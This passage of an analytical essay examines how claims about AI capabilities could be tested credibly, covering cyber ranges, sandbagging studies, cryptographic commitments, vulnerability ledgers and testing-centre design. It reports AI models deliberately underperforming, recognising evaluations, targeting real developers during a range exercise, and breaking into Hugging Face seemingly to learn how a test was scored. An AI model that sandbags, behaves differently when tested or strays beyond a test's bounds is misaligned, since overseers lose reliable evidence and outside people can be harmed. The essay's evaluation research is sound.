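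The difference mattered within weeks, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June and judged that it had passed the threshold for known weapons but not the one for new weapons. Anthropic called the second verdict "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors, which is close to what the old threshold described. For the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reached the same verdict "with some uncertainty".

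The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic moved the threshold to avoid crossing it. The new wording is more specific, the company publishes a dated record of its changes, and it continued to apply biological safeguards to these models. There is also a case for revising promises that no longer work. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, which discusses the broader rewrite of February 2026, argues that honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow. But Anthropic wrote the new definition after it had results from earlier models, including the trial in which Mythos Preview helped biologists. It could have shown whether the rewording changed the outcome by judging Mythos 5 under both versions, as CASP's assessors do when they apply the previous round's criteria alongside new ones.

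## Cyber-attack tests and findings kept secret

Trials of how much AI helps people with biology take months because they measure what people can do with a model. In most cyber-attack tests, the model works alone on a simulated network, so testers can get a result within a day or two. But a model that recognises the test might do badly on purpose. When a model finds something dangerous, its developer may also be unable to publish the evidence.

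### A network with no planted way in

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that testers use to see how far an attacker can get. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds ranges to test AI models. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one called The Last Ones, which represents a small, weakly defended company. AISI reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

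AISI then built harder ranges and published the results for the hardest, Zero Energy, on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The range represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, which contained a chain of weaknesses for the attacker to find, Zero Energy had no planted route, so nobody could be sure beforehand that there was a way in.

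The models were told to take control of the research part of the network and were given no other help. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from carrying out attacks.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

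*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports the number of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs. The fastest run probably took the five hours in the headline, since the median was three times as long.

*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reported that AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer". Twelve successes out of twelve are strong evidence of reliability on this network. A model with a 73.5% success rate would have only a 2.5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row (0.735¹² ≈ 0.025). But all the runs were on one network, and a single weakness in its design might explain every success. Zero Energy is also small, has no real users, and had no defenders watching for intruders.

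The jump from no successes to complete success probably exaggerates the difference between the models. Suppose an attack has ten steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes the attack in about 3% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it in about 90%. The difference was smaller on another set of tests, which used real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges and Sol 17%, and that neither solved any in the top category.

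### A mistake in the set-up

A mistake in the set-up of Zero Energy let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI disclosed the mistake in its report and said it had also turned off one security feature for technical reasons.

The test provides little evidence about the first stage of an attack, and without that disclosure, readers would have credited the models with a complete break-in from outside. The comparison with Sol is more reliable. If Sol's runs had the same mistake, the extra access can't explain why the other two models succeeded and Sol didn't. AISI could measure the effect of the mistake by correcting it and running the models again.

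Mistakes can also make a test harder, and DataCentreNews UK reports that AISI found such mistakes in some runs of an earlier exercise. Testers therefore need to list every departure from their plan, including those that seem harmless, because mentioning only the ones that cast doubt on an unwelcome result is cherry-picking.

GPT-6 Astra started a twelfth run, but an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped it, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). AISI left that run out, so "every completed run" refers to 11 runs. First Proof did the opposite when ProofCouncil lost one of its ten mathematics problems to a server failure, and counted the problem as unsolved. Either rule is reasonable if the testers choose it beforehand. The choice makes little difference here, because counting the stopped run as a failure would still give 11 out of 12, or 92%.

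### The AI Cyber Challenge

The US defence research agency DARPA used a stricter design in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Competitors built systems to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software. In the final, seven finished systems worked without human help on tasks their builders had not seen. As in the K Prize for coding, the builders could not adjust their entries to suit the tasks.

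DARPA's organisers had planted flaws in real programs, so they could count how many of these the systems missed. Between them, the seven systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. AISI can't calculate a similar success rate for Zero Energy because it doesn't know how many ways there are to break in. But planted flaws may be easier to find than the ones programmers leave by accident.

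The winning team received $4 million, so every team had a good reason to get the best performance out of its AI models.

### When a low score is welcome

A low score on a test for danger helps a developer to release its model, so some of the usual precautions have to be reversed. For example, a limit on computing effort makes a claim of high capability more credible, but it weakens a claim that a model is safe. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), so a limit of 70 million would have turned at least half of its successes into failures. A plan for such a test should therefore set a minimum effort as well as a maximum.

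Repeated attempts need different treatment too. Reporting the best of ten runs is misleading in a product launch, but an attacker may need to succeed only once. If a model succeeds in 30% of independent attempts, as Mythos Preview did on The Last Ones, the chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97.

That figure is too high for a network whose defenders would notice the first failed attempt and respond.

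Developers sometimes want high scores on hacking tests, since a powerful hacking model impresses customers. Tom's Hardware called Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview a sales pitch and pointed out that the company had extrapolated its figure of thousands of severe flaws from 198 reports that people had reviewed. An outside tester such as AISI is useful whether the developer wants high or low scores, because it doesn't sell the model.

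### Models that recognise a test or hold back

Even a careful outside tester can get a misleadingly low score if the model detects that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing. Current models may well do better. The researchers asked the question directly, so the study doesn't show how often models detect tests unprompted or change their behavior when they do.

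Models can also mistake the real world for a test. In 2026 AISI ran seven models 122 times on two ranges, with internet access deliberately switched on, and some of the agents targeted real developers. One agent, built on Claude Mythos 5, reasoned that GitHub was probably real. It still seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. We can't tell from this single case how often models make such mistakes.

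In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that the agents' main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored.

A model may also underperform deliberately, which is often called sandbagging. In December 2024 Apollo Research gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a multiplication test. The model's accuracy was 34% when it could read a document saying that a high score would lead to the removal of some of its abilities, compared with 99% when it had a reason to do well. Apollo created the incentive on purpose, so the experiment shows that a model can underperform strategically, but not how often models do so in real evaluations.

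*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study by AISI and others, tested whether auditors can detect models that deliberately underperform. One team prepared five models and trained some of them to hide their abilities. A second team, which was not told which ones, could not reliably identify them. But further training on a single correct demonstration of the task brought out the full ability of those models. It sometimes improved the others too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had underperformed on purpose. This uncertainty matters less in a safety test, because testers mainly need to know the most a model can do.

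High scores therefore deserve more trust than low ones, because a model can fail on purpose but can't break into a new network without the ability to do so. The Astra models' successes on Zero Energy are good evidence of their abilities, while Sol's failures are weaker evidence of its limits.

### A discovery without published evidence

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) does not identify the affected algorithms, and the companies are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They say there is no immediate threat to the public, and that the weaknesses do not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers.

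Secrecy is reasonable here, because a full description could help attackers before users have switched to safer methods. But outsiders can't check the claim as they can check a published proof. Anthropic had been more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and another on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. According to the blog Cryptography Engineering (2026), anyone can verify an attack like the one on HAWK by running the code. The AES result is harder to check, because it speeds up an attack that remains impractical.

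The best public evidence for the December discoveries comes from the British government. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists on 3 December that someone had made a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms in current use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse would not say who had made it. But the US National Security Agency had said the day before that AI companies had disclosed such discoveries, and the joint statement confirms that the US announcement referred to theirs.

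The NCSC has no product to promote, so its confirmation is much stronger evidence than the companies' own word. Both companies are also moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned, and they would be unlikely to take on that expense to support a false claim. The weaknesses are therefore very likely real. There is much less public evidence about how much of the work the AI did, how serious the weaknesses are, or whether the two companies found the same ones.

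### How a commitment could help

The companies' statement doesn't contain a cryptographic commitment, which would have exposed any later change to their account of the discovery. The procedure has five steps.

1. The company writes a complete document, including the affected algorithm, the weakness, the proof or code, the model it used and the help that people gave.
2. It adds a long random string to the document.
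3. It puts the result through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short code. With the function SHA-3-512, the code always has 128 characters, and changing one comma in the document produces a completely different code.
4. It publishes the code, and outsiders save dated copies.
5. When the danger has passed, it publishes the document and the random string. Anyone can then compute the code again and compare it with the saved copy.

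The random string prevents outsiders from guessing what the document says. Suppose the document contained only the sentence "We have broken algorithm X", and X could be any of 100 algorithms. Without the random string, an outsider could compute the codes for all 100 sentences in less than a second and see which one matched.

The hash function prevents the company from switching documents, because preparing two documents with the same SHA-3-512 code would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, or roughly 1 followed by 77 zeros. This assumes that the hash function is sound. The companies have not said which algorithms are affected, so a cautious outsider might ask for codes from two unrelated hash functions. The company would then have to defeat both at once to switch documents.

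A commitment does not show that the document is true or that an AI model made the discovery, because the company writes the document itself. The company might never reveal the document, or might commit to many and reveal only the best. It may also have had the document for months before publishing the code.

Government agencies could make a commitment more useful while the document is still secret. If the NCSC examined the document, computed the code itself and published the code with its verdict, readers would know that "valid" referred to that exact text. The companies could not later apply the verdict to a broader claim.

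### Anthropic's ledger of software flaws

Anthropic did use commitments for the flaws that its models found in open-source software in 2026. Its public dashboard listed 7,349 codes as of 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). Each code commits the company to the details of a finding that it has reported, or plans to report, to the software's maintainers. By that date, Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings in 680 projects, and the maintainers had fixed 629 of them.

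The method is similar to the one above. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the sealed document contains a description of the flaw, the steps for reproducing it and the first estimates of how serious it is. Anthropic publishes the document once the maintainers have had time to fix the flaw. If an outside security firm has since changed its estimate, the dashboard shows the new one beside the original, so readers can see any changes made in hindsight. The listed contents do not include a random string, but an outsider would struggle to guess a long technical description word for word.

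Anthropic also says it never removes a code. Withdrawn and duplicate findings stay on the list with a label, so the company can't make many commitments and quietly delete the failures. In November, three of the dashboard's totals fell because Anthropic discovered that many reported findings were duplicates, and it explained the change on the site.

The dates are less reliable. The "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed or published the code. Proving when a code appeared requires an independent copy of the list from that time. The fields listed for the sealed documents also don't include which model found the flaw or what help it had from people. Readers can therefore use the ledger to establish what Anthropic knew and, with saved copies, roughly when, but not how much Claude did unaided.

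In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity criticised an early version of the dashboard for leaving out a flaw that already had a public identification number and for showing only 27 fixed findings, although Anthropic had mentioned 88 published advisories. Ten findings were past the company's 90-day limit for publication. The missing flaw was on the dashboard by November, but the criticism shows why outsiders have to check that a list of commitments is complete and that the company opens each one on time.

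The ledger has at least made Anthropic's claims easier to test than they were in April. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%) as real flaws. Anthropic pays closest attention to the findings that look most serious, so this rate may not apply to the rest of the 37,966 candidates its models have produced. The firms also work with Anthropic. Anthropic considers the number of fixes a slow but more reliable measure, because maintainers decide for themselves whether a flaw is worth fixing.

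## What the cases share and where the earthquake comparison fails

Readers of Anthropic's ledger have to take on trust how much of the work the model did. In other tests, what readers must take on trust depends on who controlled the entries, the answers and the scoring.

| Test | Fixed in advance | Who was blind to what | Who ran it | Source of the answers | Main threat that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
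| VAN's earthquake predictions | The predictions, but no agreed rules for success | Everyone, to future earthquakes | VAN and its critics, separately | Earthquakes | Hindsight adjustment |
| Earthquake testing centres | Forecasts, data source and scoring | Everyone, to future earthquakes | The centres | Earthquakes | Hindsight adjustment, when testers replace a scoring rule |
| CASP (proteins) | Sequences, deadlines and main score | Predictors to the structures, assessors to the predictors' names | Organisers and outside assessors | Laboratories | Contamination, if a laboratory's result leaks |
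| SWE-bench Verified | Tasks and software tests | Nobody reliably, since the fixes are public | Developers and outside groups | Old bug fixes | Contamination |
| Chatbot Arena | Voting and scoring method | Voters, to the models' names | Arena | Visitors' votes | Cherry-picking among private variants |
| K Prize (coding) | Entries and target score | Entrants, to the tasks | Organisers | Later bug fixes | Little, within the contest itself |
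| First Proof, June round | Problems, time limit and pass mark | Entrants to the problems, referees to the systems' names | Organisers | Unpublished proofs | Contamination, if a problem leaks |
| Forecasting tournaments | Questions, deadlines and scoring | Everyone, to future events | Organisers | Later events | Cherry-picking one lucky entry among many |
| Next-model registration | Prompts, scoring and the rule for choosing a model | Researchers, to the next model's output | The researchers | Cases with known answers | Cherry-picking among unpublished plans |
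| Active Site (biology) | Main outcome and random assignment | Graders and analysts, to who had AI | Active Site | Laboratory results | Hindsight adjustment, in the unregistered analyses |
| Zero Energy (cyber-attack) | The network and the goal | Everyone, to whether there was a way in | AISI | The simulated network | Hindsight adjustment, in deciding which runs count |

Contamination was easiest to prevent when the answers did not exist yet, as in the earthquake forecasts, the K Prize and the forecasting tournaments. CASP and First Proof depended instead on people keeping the answers secret. Publishing a list of every attempt is enough to prevent cherry-picking and requires no secrecy, but Arena still does not publish one.

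None of the AI tests in the table applied all the earthquake centres' requirements to the leading companies' models. The K Prize came closest in design, but those companies could not enter their best models. First Proof tested some of their public models, which stayed on the companies' own computers.

### The argument for the seismologists' standard

Someone who wants AI developers to adopt the seismologists' standard could argue as follows.

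1. Contamination, cherry-picking and hindsight adjustment can distort AI results enough to change the conclusion.
2. Testers can prevent all three by fixing the claim, method and scoring before anyone can know the answers, and by publishing every entry.
3. Developers have too much at stake to do this reliably for their own models, so an independent centre has to do it.
4. A centre can put the important claims about AI into a form that it can score.
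5. The results are worth the cost and the delay.

If all five statements are true, developers should submit their important claims to such a centre.

There is good evidence that the three threats can change a conclusion. ERNIE fell from first to last of four models when researchers marked its leaked answers wrong. Nobody knows how common such reversals are, because developers seldom publish enough to check. Carro and colleagues looked at recent system cards from some of the largest developers and found very little about why the companies chose the benchmarks they reported or whether they had tried others.

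The precautions also work, though not completely. Three hybrid earthquake forecasts that had beaten HKJ on old earthquakes did worse than HKJ on new ones, and only a test on new data could have revealed that. But rules fixed in advance prevent hindsight adjustment only in the cases their writers thought of.

A claim needs an independent centre when outsiders can't check it themselves. Anyone with enough computing power can check a proof written in Lean, so it hardly matters that the company announcing it wants it to be right. But readers have to take a company's word for its score on an internal benchmark. Earthquake predictions were once in a similar position, and Schorlemmer and colleagues write that peer review was not enough to settle many of the disputes about them.

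The fourth statement is the weakest. A centre can score the claim that a model solves 70% of a certain kind of task, but not the claim that nobody could ever use the model to build a weapon. A company may need to make something close to the second claim before a release.

Cost is a smaller obstacle than delay. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, less than 0.4% of the $500 million in annual revenue above which California, New York and Illinois treat a company as a large AI developer. For an ordinary product claim, a sealed test may not be worth the expense or the delay.

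The argument therefore supports a narrower standard than its conclusion suggests. It is strongest when the claim is that a model can do something, outsiders cannot check that claim, and an important decision depends on it. Five differences between earthquakes and AI could weaken the argument even in those cases.

### People have to write the tasks

Earthquakes happen whether or not anyone is running a test, but most AI tasks exist only because somebody wrote them, and the writer decides what they cover and how hard they are. Seismologists learn something about a forecast when California has twice as many earthquakes as predicted, whereas a model's score may double on a new batch of tasks just because the writers made the batch easier.

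Good tasks are also running short. METR measures models by their time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that a model is expected to complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. Cotra (2026) reported in March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, that the best models could do almost all of METR's tasks. The estimated time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer tasks. It also asked models to design evaluations, but its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

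Some human activities, such as solving protein structures and fixing bugs, produce new questions almost as steadily as faults produce earthquakes. A testing centre could draw its tasks from these activities and run an unchanged older model on every batch to check whether the difficulty had shifted. This would work for coding, forecasting and much of cybersecurity, but not for biological weapons, where someone has to design harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones.

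### Developers and models can react

An earthquake is the same whether or not a testing centre records it. But AI developers can study last year's test and train on similar tasks, and some models can recognise when they are being tested and behave differently.

Seismologists have faced the first of these problems, since forecasters can also adjust a method to suit old data. They solved it by scoring each version only on earthquakes after its submission date, and fresh tasks serve the same purpose for AI. The model's reactions have no counterpart in seismology, and they mainly make low scores less reliable.

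Further training on correct examples can bring out an ability that a model was hiding. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that this requires people who can supply the examples. If a model could find a kind of security flaw that no human had discovered, nobody would have examples to train it on.

### A low score may reflect a lack of effort

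Barnett and Thiergart also describe how much elicitation can change a result. On CyberSecEval 2, a security benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. Another project, Naptime, then gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71% of the flaws in a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a test can show that a model has at least a certain level of capability, but can't rule out that it has more.

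Earthquake tests have the same limit, so this difference is smaller than it looks. Every Californian forecast that Bayona and colleagues tested on the decade after 2010 failed the Poisson number test, but that did not prove better forecasts were impossible, because a testing centre scores only the forecasts it receives. For AI, the entry would be a model together with its prompts, tools and computing budget, and a claim about that combination can be tested.

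To test claims about danger, a centre could let several teams compete using the same model and pay a prize for the highest score. If the teams had better access than any attacker, their failure would be useful evidence about whether people could misuse the model, although Barnett and Thiergart think current evaluations fall well short of this. The evidence loses its value if the developer publishes the model's weights or somebody steals them, because attackers can then do everything the testers did and keep trying for years.

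### Models change faster than slow tests

On METR's mostly software-based tasks, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues, they will grow over t months by a factor of

2^(t / 3.6)

That is about 3.2 over six months, roughly the gap between the last session of Active Site's trial and the publication of its results, and about 10 over a year. Over five years, the length of the first Californian contest, the formula gives about 100,000. That last figure is not a forecast, but a five-year test of an AI model would end long after people had stopped using the model.

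The doubling time is fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data using several ways of allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves were less reliable, because a systematic error in the human times could make them wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

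However, a good AI test can be quick. The Californian contest took five years because strong earthquakes are rare, but a centre with several hundred tasks ready could run them all at once. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15 hours. Writing and checking the tasks takes much longer, but the centre can do that before the model exists.

Trials with human participants are harder to shorten. Seismologists have a similar problem with hazard models that cover 50 years, and Schorlemmer and colleagues suggest testing parts of such models separately. Biologists could run short trials of single laboratory steps. A beginner who can do each step may still fail to put them together, so occasional long trials would still be needed as a check.

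### A fair test can measure the wrong thing

Blinding makes a score more trustworthy without making the task more relevant. In a 2025 call for proposals, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy asked for tests with "construct validity", meaning that scores should track real-world performance. A model might do very well on sealed coding problems and still be bad at deciding which problems are worth solving. Newsroom America reported that in METR's November tests, models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding, and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

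Even within software, the time a task takes people can be a misleading measure of how hard it is for AI, and sealing the tasks would not correct this. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

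A defender of the comparison could reply that seismologists also test a proxy. People want to know how hard the ground will shake under their house, but the Californian contest counted earthquakes in map cells. Schorlemmer and colleagues say that tests of shaking hazard at a single site have very little statistical power, so only forecasts for whole regions can be tested meaningfully. An imperfect measure can still be useful if testers check how well it predicts what they care about.

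A centre could treat that link as another claim to register. For example, it might predict that engineers will finish real projects at least 30% faster with any model that scores above 70%, and then test this in a trial. Such predictions can fail, as Apollo Research found with its early tests for scheming. A centre that published its failed predictions would show readers how far to trust its scores.

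### What a testing centre for AI would need

A testing centre would first need submissions that cannot change, so the developer would register a model with its prompts, tools and spending limit before the centre opened the tasks. Few companies would hand over the weights of their best model, but a company could publish a cryptographic commitment to them. An inspector in the company's data centre could then confirm that the model being tested was the registered one.

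The centre would also need a steady supply of sealed tasks. It should retire any task that has reached a company's ordinary servers, then publish it so that outsiders can look for faults like those in SWE-bench Verified. Open Philanthropy recommends keeping a representative part of each benchmark private and comparing scores on the public and private parts. A large gap would suggest contamination.

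Each round should include at least one unchanged reference model, preferably one with public weights, since no company can withdraw it. The centre should list the entries before it runs them and publish every one, including failures and withdrawals.

Finally, the funding should come from people who have no say in the results. Public agencies and a charity paid for the earthquake centres. AI companies could contribute through a compulsory levy, as long as they could not choose the tester or stop paying after a bad score.

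### How many tasks it would take

Suppose an old model solves 60% of a certain kind of task and a new one solves 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, the centre must give each model about

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

tasks. Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 0.6 and 0.7, and p̄ is their average, 0.65. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The answer is 356 tasks per model, or 712 if each model gets its own random sample. Telling 60% from 65% would take about 1,470 per model. First Proof had ten problems in a round.

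The centre needs far fewer tasks if it gives both models the same ones, because only the tasks on which their results differ affect the comparison. If the new model alone solves 15% of the tasks and the old model alone solves 5%, about 155 shared tasks are enough. Similarities between tasks increase the number needed. If the models get separate samples, the tasks come in families of five, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.2, the centre needs 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as many tasks as it would if they were unrelated, or about 640 per model.

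These numbers of tasks are manageable for a coding test, since Badertdinov and colleagues collected more than 21,000 automatically. Long tasks would take much more work. Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at task lengths of up to 27 hours. If a skilled person tried each of 356 tasks of that length to check that it was fair and solvable, the work would take about 9,600 hours, or roughly five years for one person. At an assumed $100 an hour, it would cost about $960,000. Open Philanthropy expected to award between $200,000 and $5 million per project, so a single grant could pay for one such set, but a new set every few months would need permanent funding.

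### How the US government tests face recognition

NIST has run something close to this for years. In its face recognition tests, developers submit finished software, and NIST runs it on its own computers against photographs it does not share with them. NIST says one study tested nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers on more than 18 million images of more than 8 million people. A related video test is free and open to developers worldwide, according to NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024*.

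*Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) sets out the rules for NIST's tests of face recognition software. Before the real test, NIST checks that the software gives the same output on its computers as on the developer's. The software may not learn from the test images or contact any server. If NIST catches it trying to do so, it stops all of that organisation's tests and deletes its reports. A developer may submit only once every four months, partly to limit how fast it can tune its software to the test data.

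NIST's rules have gaps by the seismologists' standard. NIST may leave older algorithms out of tests on new images, so a test might not include an equivalent of HKJ. If software crashes or runs too slowly, NIST asks for a new version and does not have to publish the failure.

The main obstacles to copying the scheme are practical. NIST can run face recognition software on its own machines, whereas the largest AI models need expensive hardware and their owners guard the weights. NIST can also use visa photographs and mugshots that governments collect for other purposes, but someone would have to write the tasks for an AI test. The submission limit would not suit AI either, although NIST has kept it for its main face recognition tests. At the current pace, time horizons would more than double between entries. A centre for AI could instead allow one entry for each model a company releases, and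 use new tasks to prevent companies from tuning their models to the test.

### Government institutes and outside evaluators

Government AI institutes are the most likely hosts, since some, such as AISI, already test models and don't sell any. But participation in NIST's new programme of blind tests for AI models is voluntary, and an institute that relies on volunteers cannot insist on conditions that companies dislike, such as publishing every entry. Open Philanthropy warned in 2025 that outside evaluators already had trouble getting enough access, and expected tighter security to make this worse.

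Access does not guarantee publication either. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to report that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the removed evidence, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing. A centre that published only scores, entries and retired tasks would have less to redact, because it would not need to describe how a company builds its models.

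### What the law requires

Illinois requires more outside scrutiny of AI developers than any other US state. From January 2028, large developers must hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance with the state's new AI safety act (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). A developer counts as large if it has annual revenue above $500 million and trains models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large developers must publish a redacted audit report within 30 days. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California and New York do not require independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

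These audits cover paperwork and procedures, and need not include any test of a model. Each developer writes its own framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the thresholds that would trigger extra safeguards. The auditor checks whether the company is following the act and its "own standards" (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026), so a company that promised a weak test and carried it out could pass.

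The auditor also works for the company it audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as it left the state senate, bars either side from having a financial interest in the other and forbids payments that depend on the result. Those rules remove the most obvious conflicts, but the company still chooses the auditor. A qualified auditor may also be hard to find. The Chicago Tribune opinion column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) argues that the act describes a profession that does not yet exist.

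None of the three state laws requires a developer to register a test before running it, submit a model to sealed tasks or publish every attempt. In Illinois, a developer must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model and state how far outside evaluators were involved, but it may report no outside involvement. According to Carro and colleagues, companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must carry out state-of-the-art evaluations of serious risks. An evaluation can be state-of-the-art without the seismologists' safeguards.

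The Illinois act could still help a testing centre. If a company promised in its framework to register its tests, use an outside centre and publish every result, auditors would have to check each year whether it had done so. The act also lets the state charge large developers a shared fee to cover the cost of administering the act. Legislators could fund a testing centre in the same way, but the current fee does not pay for testing models.
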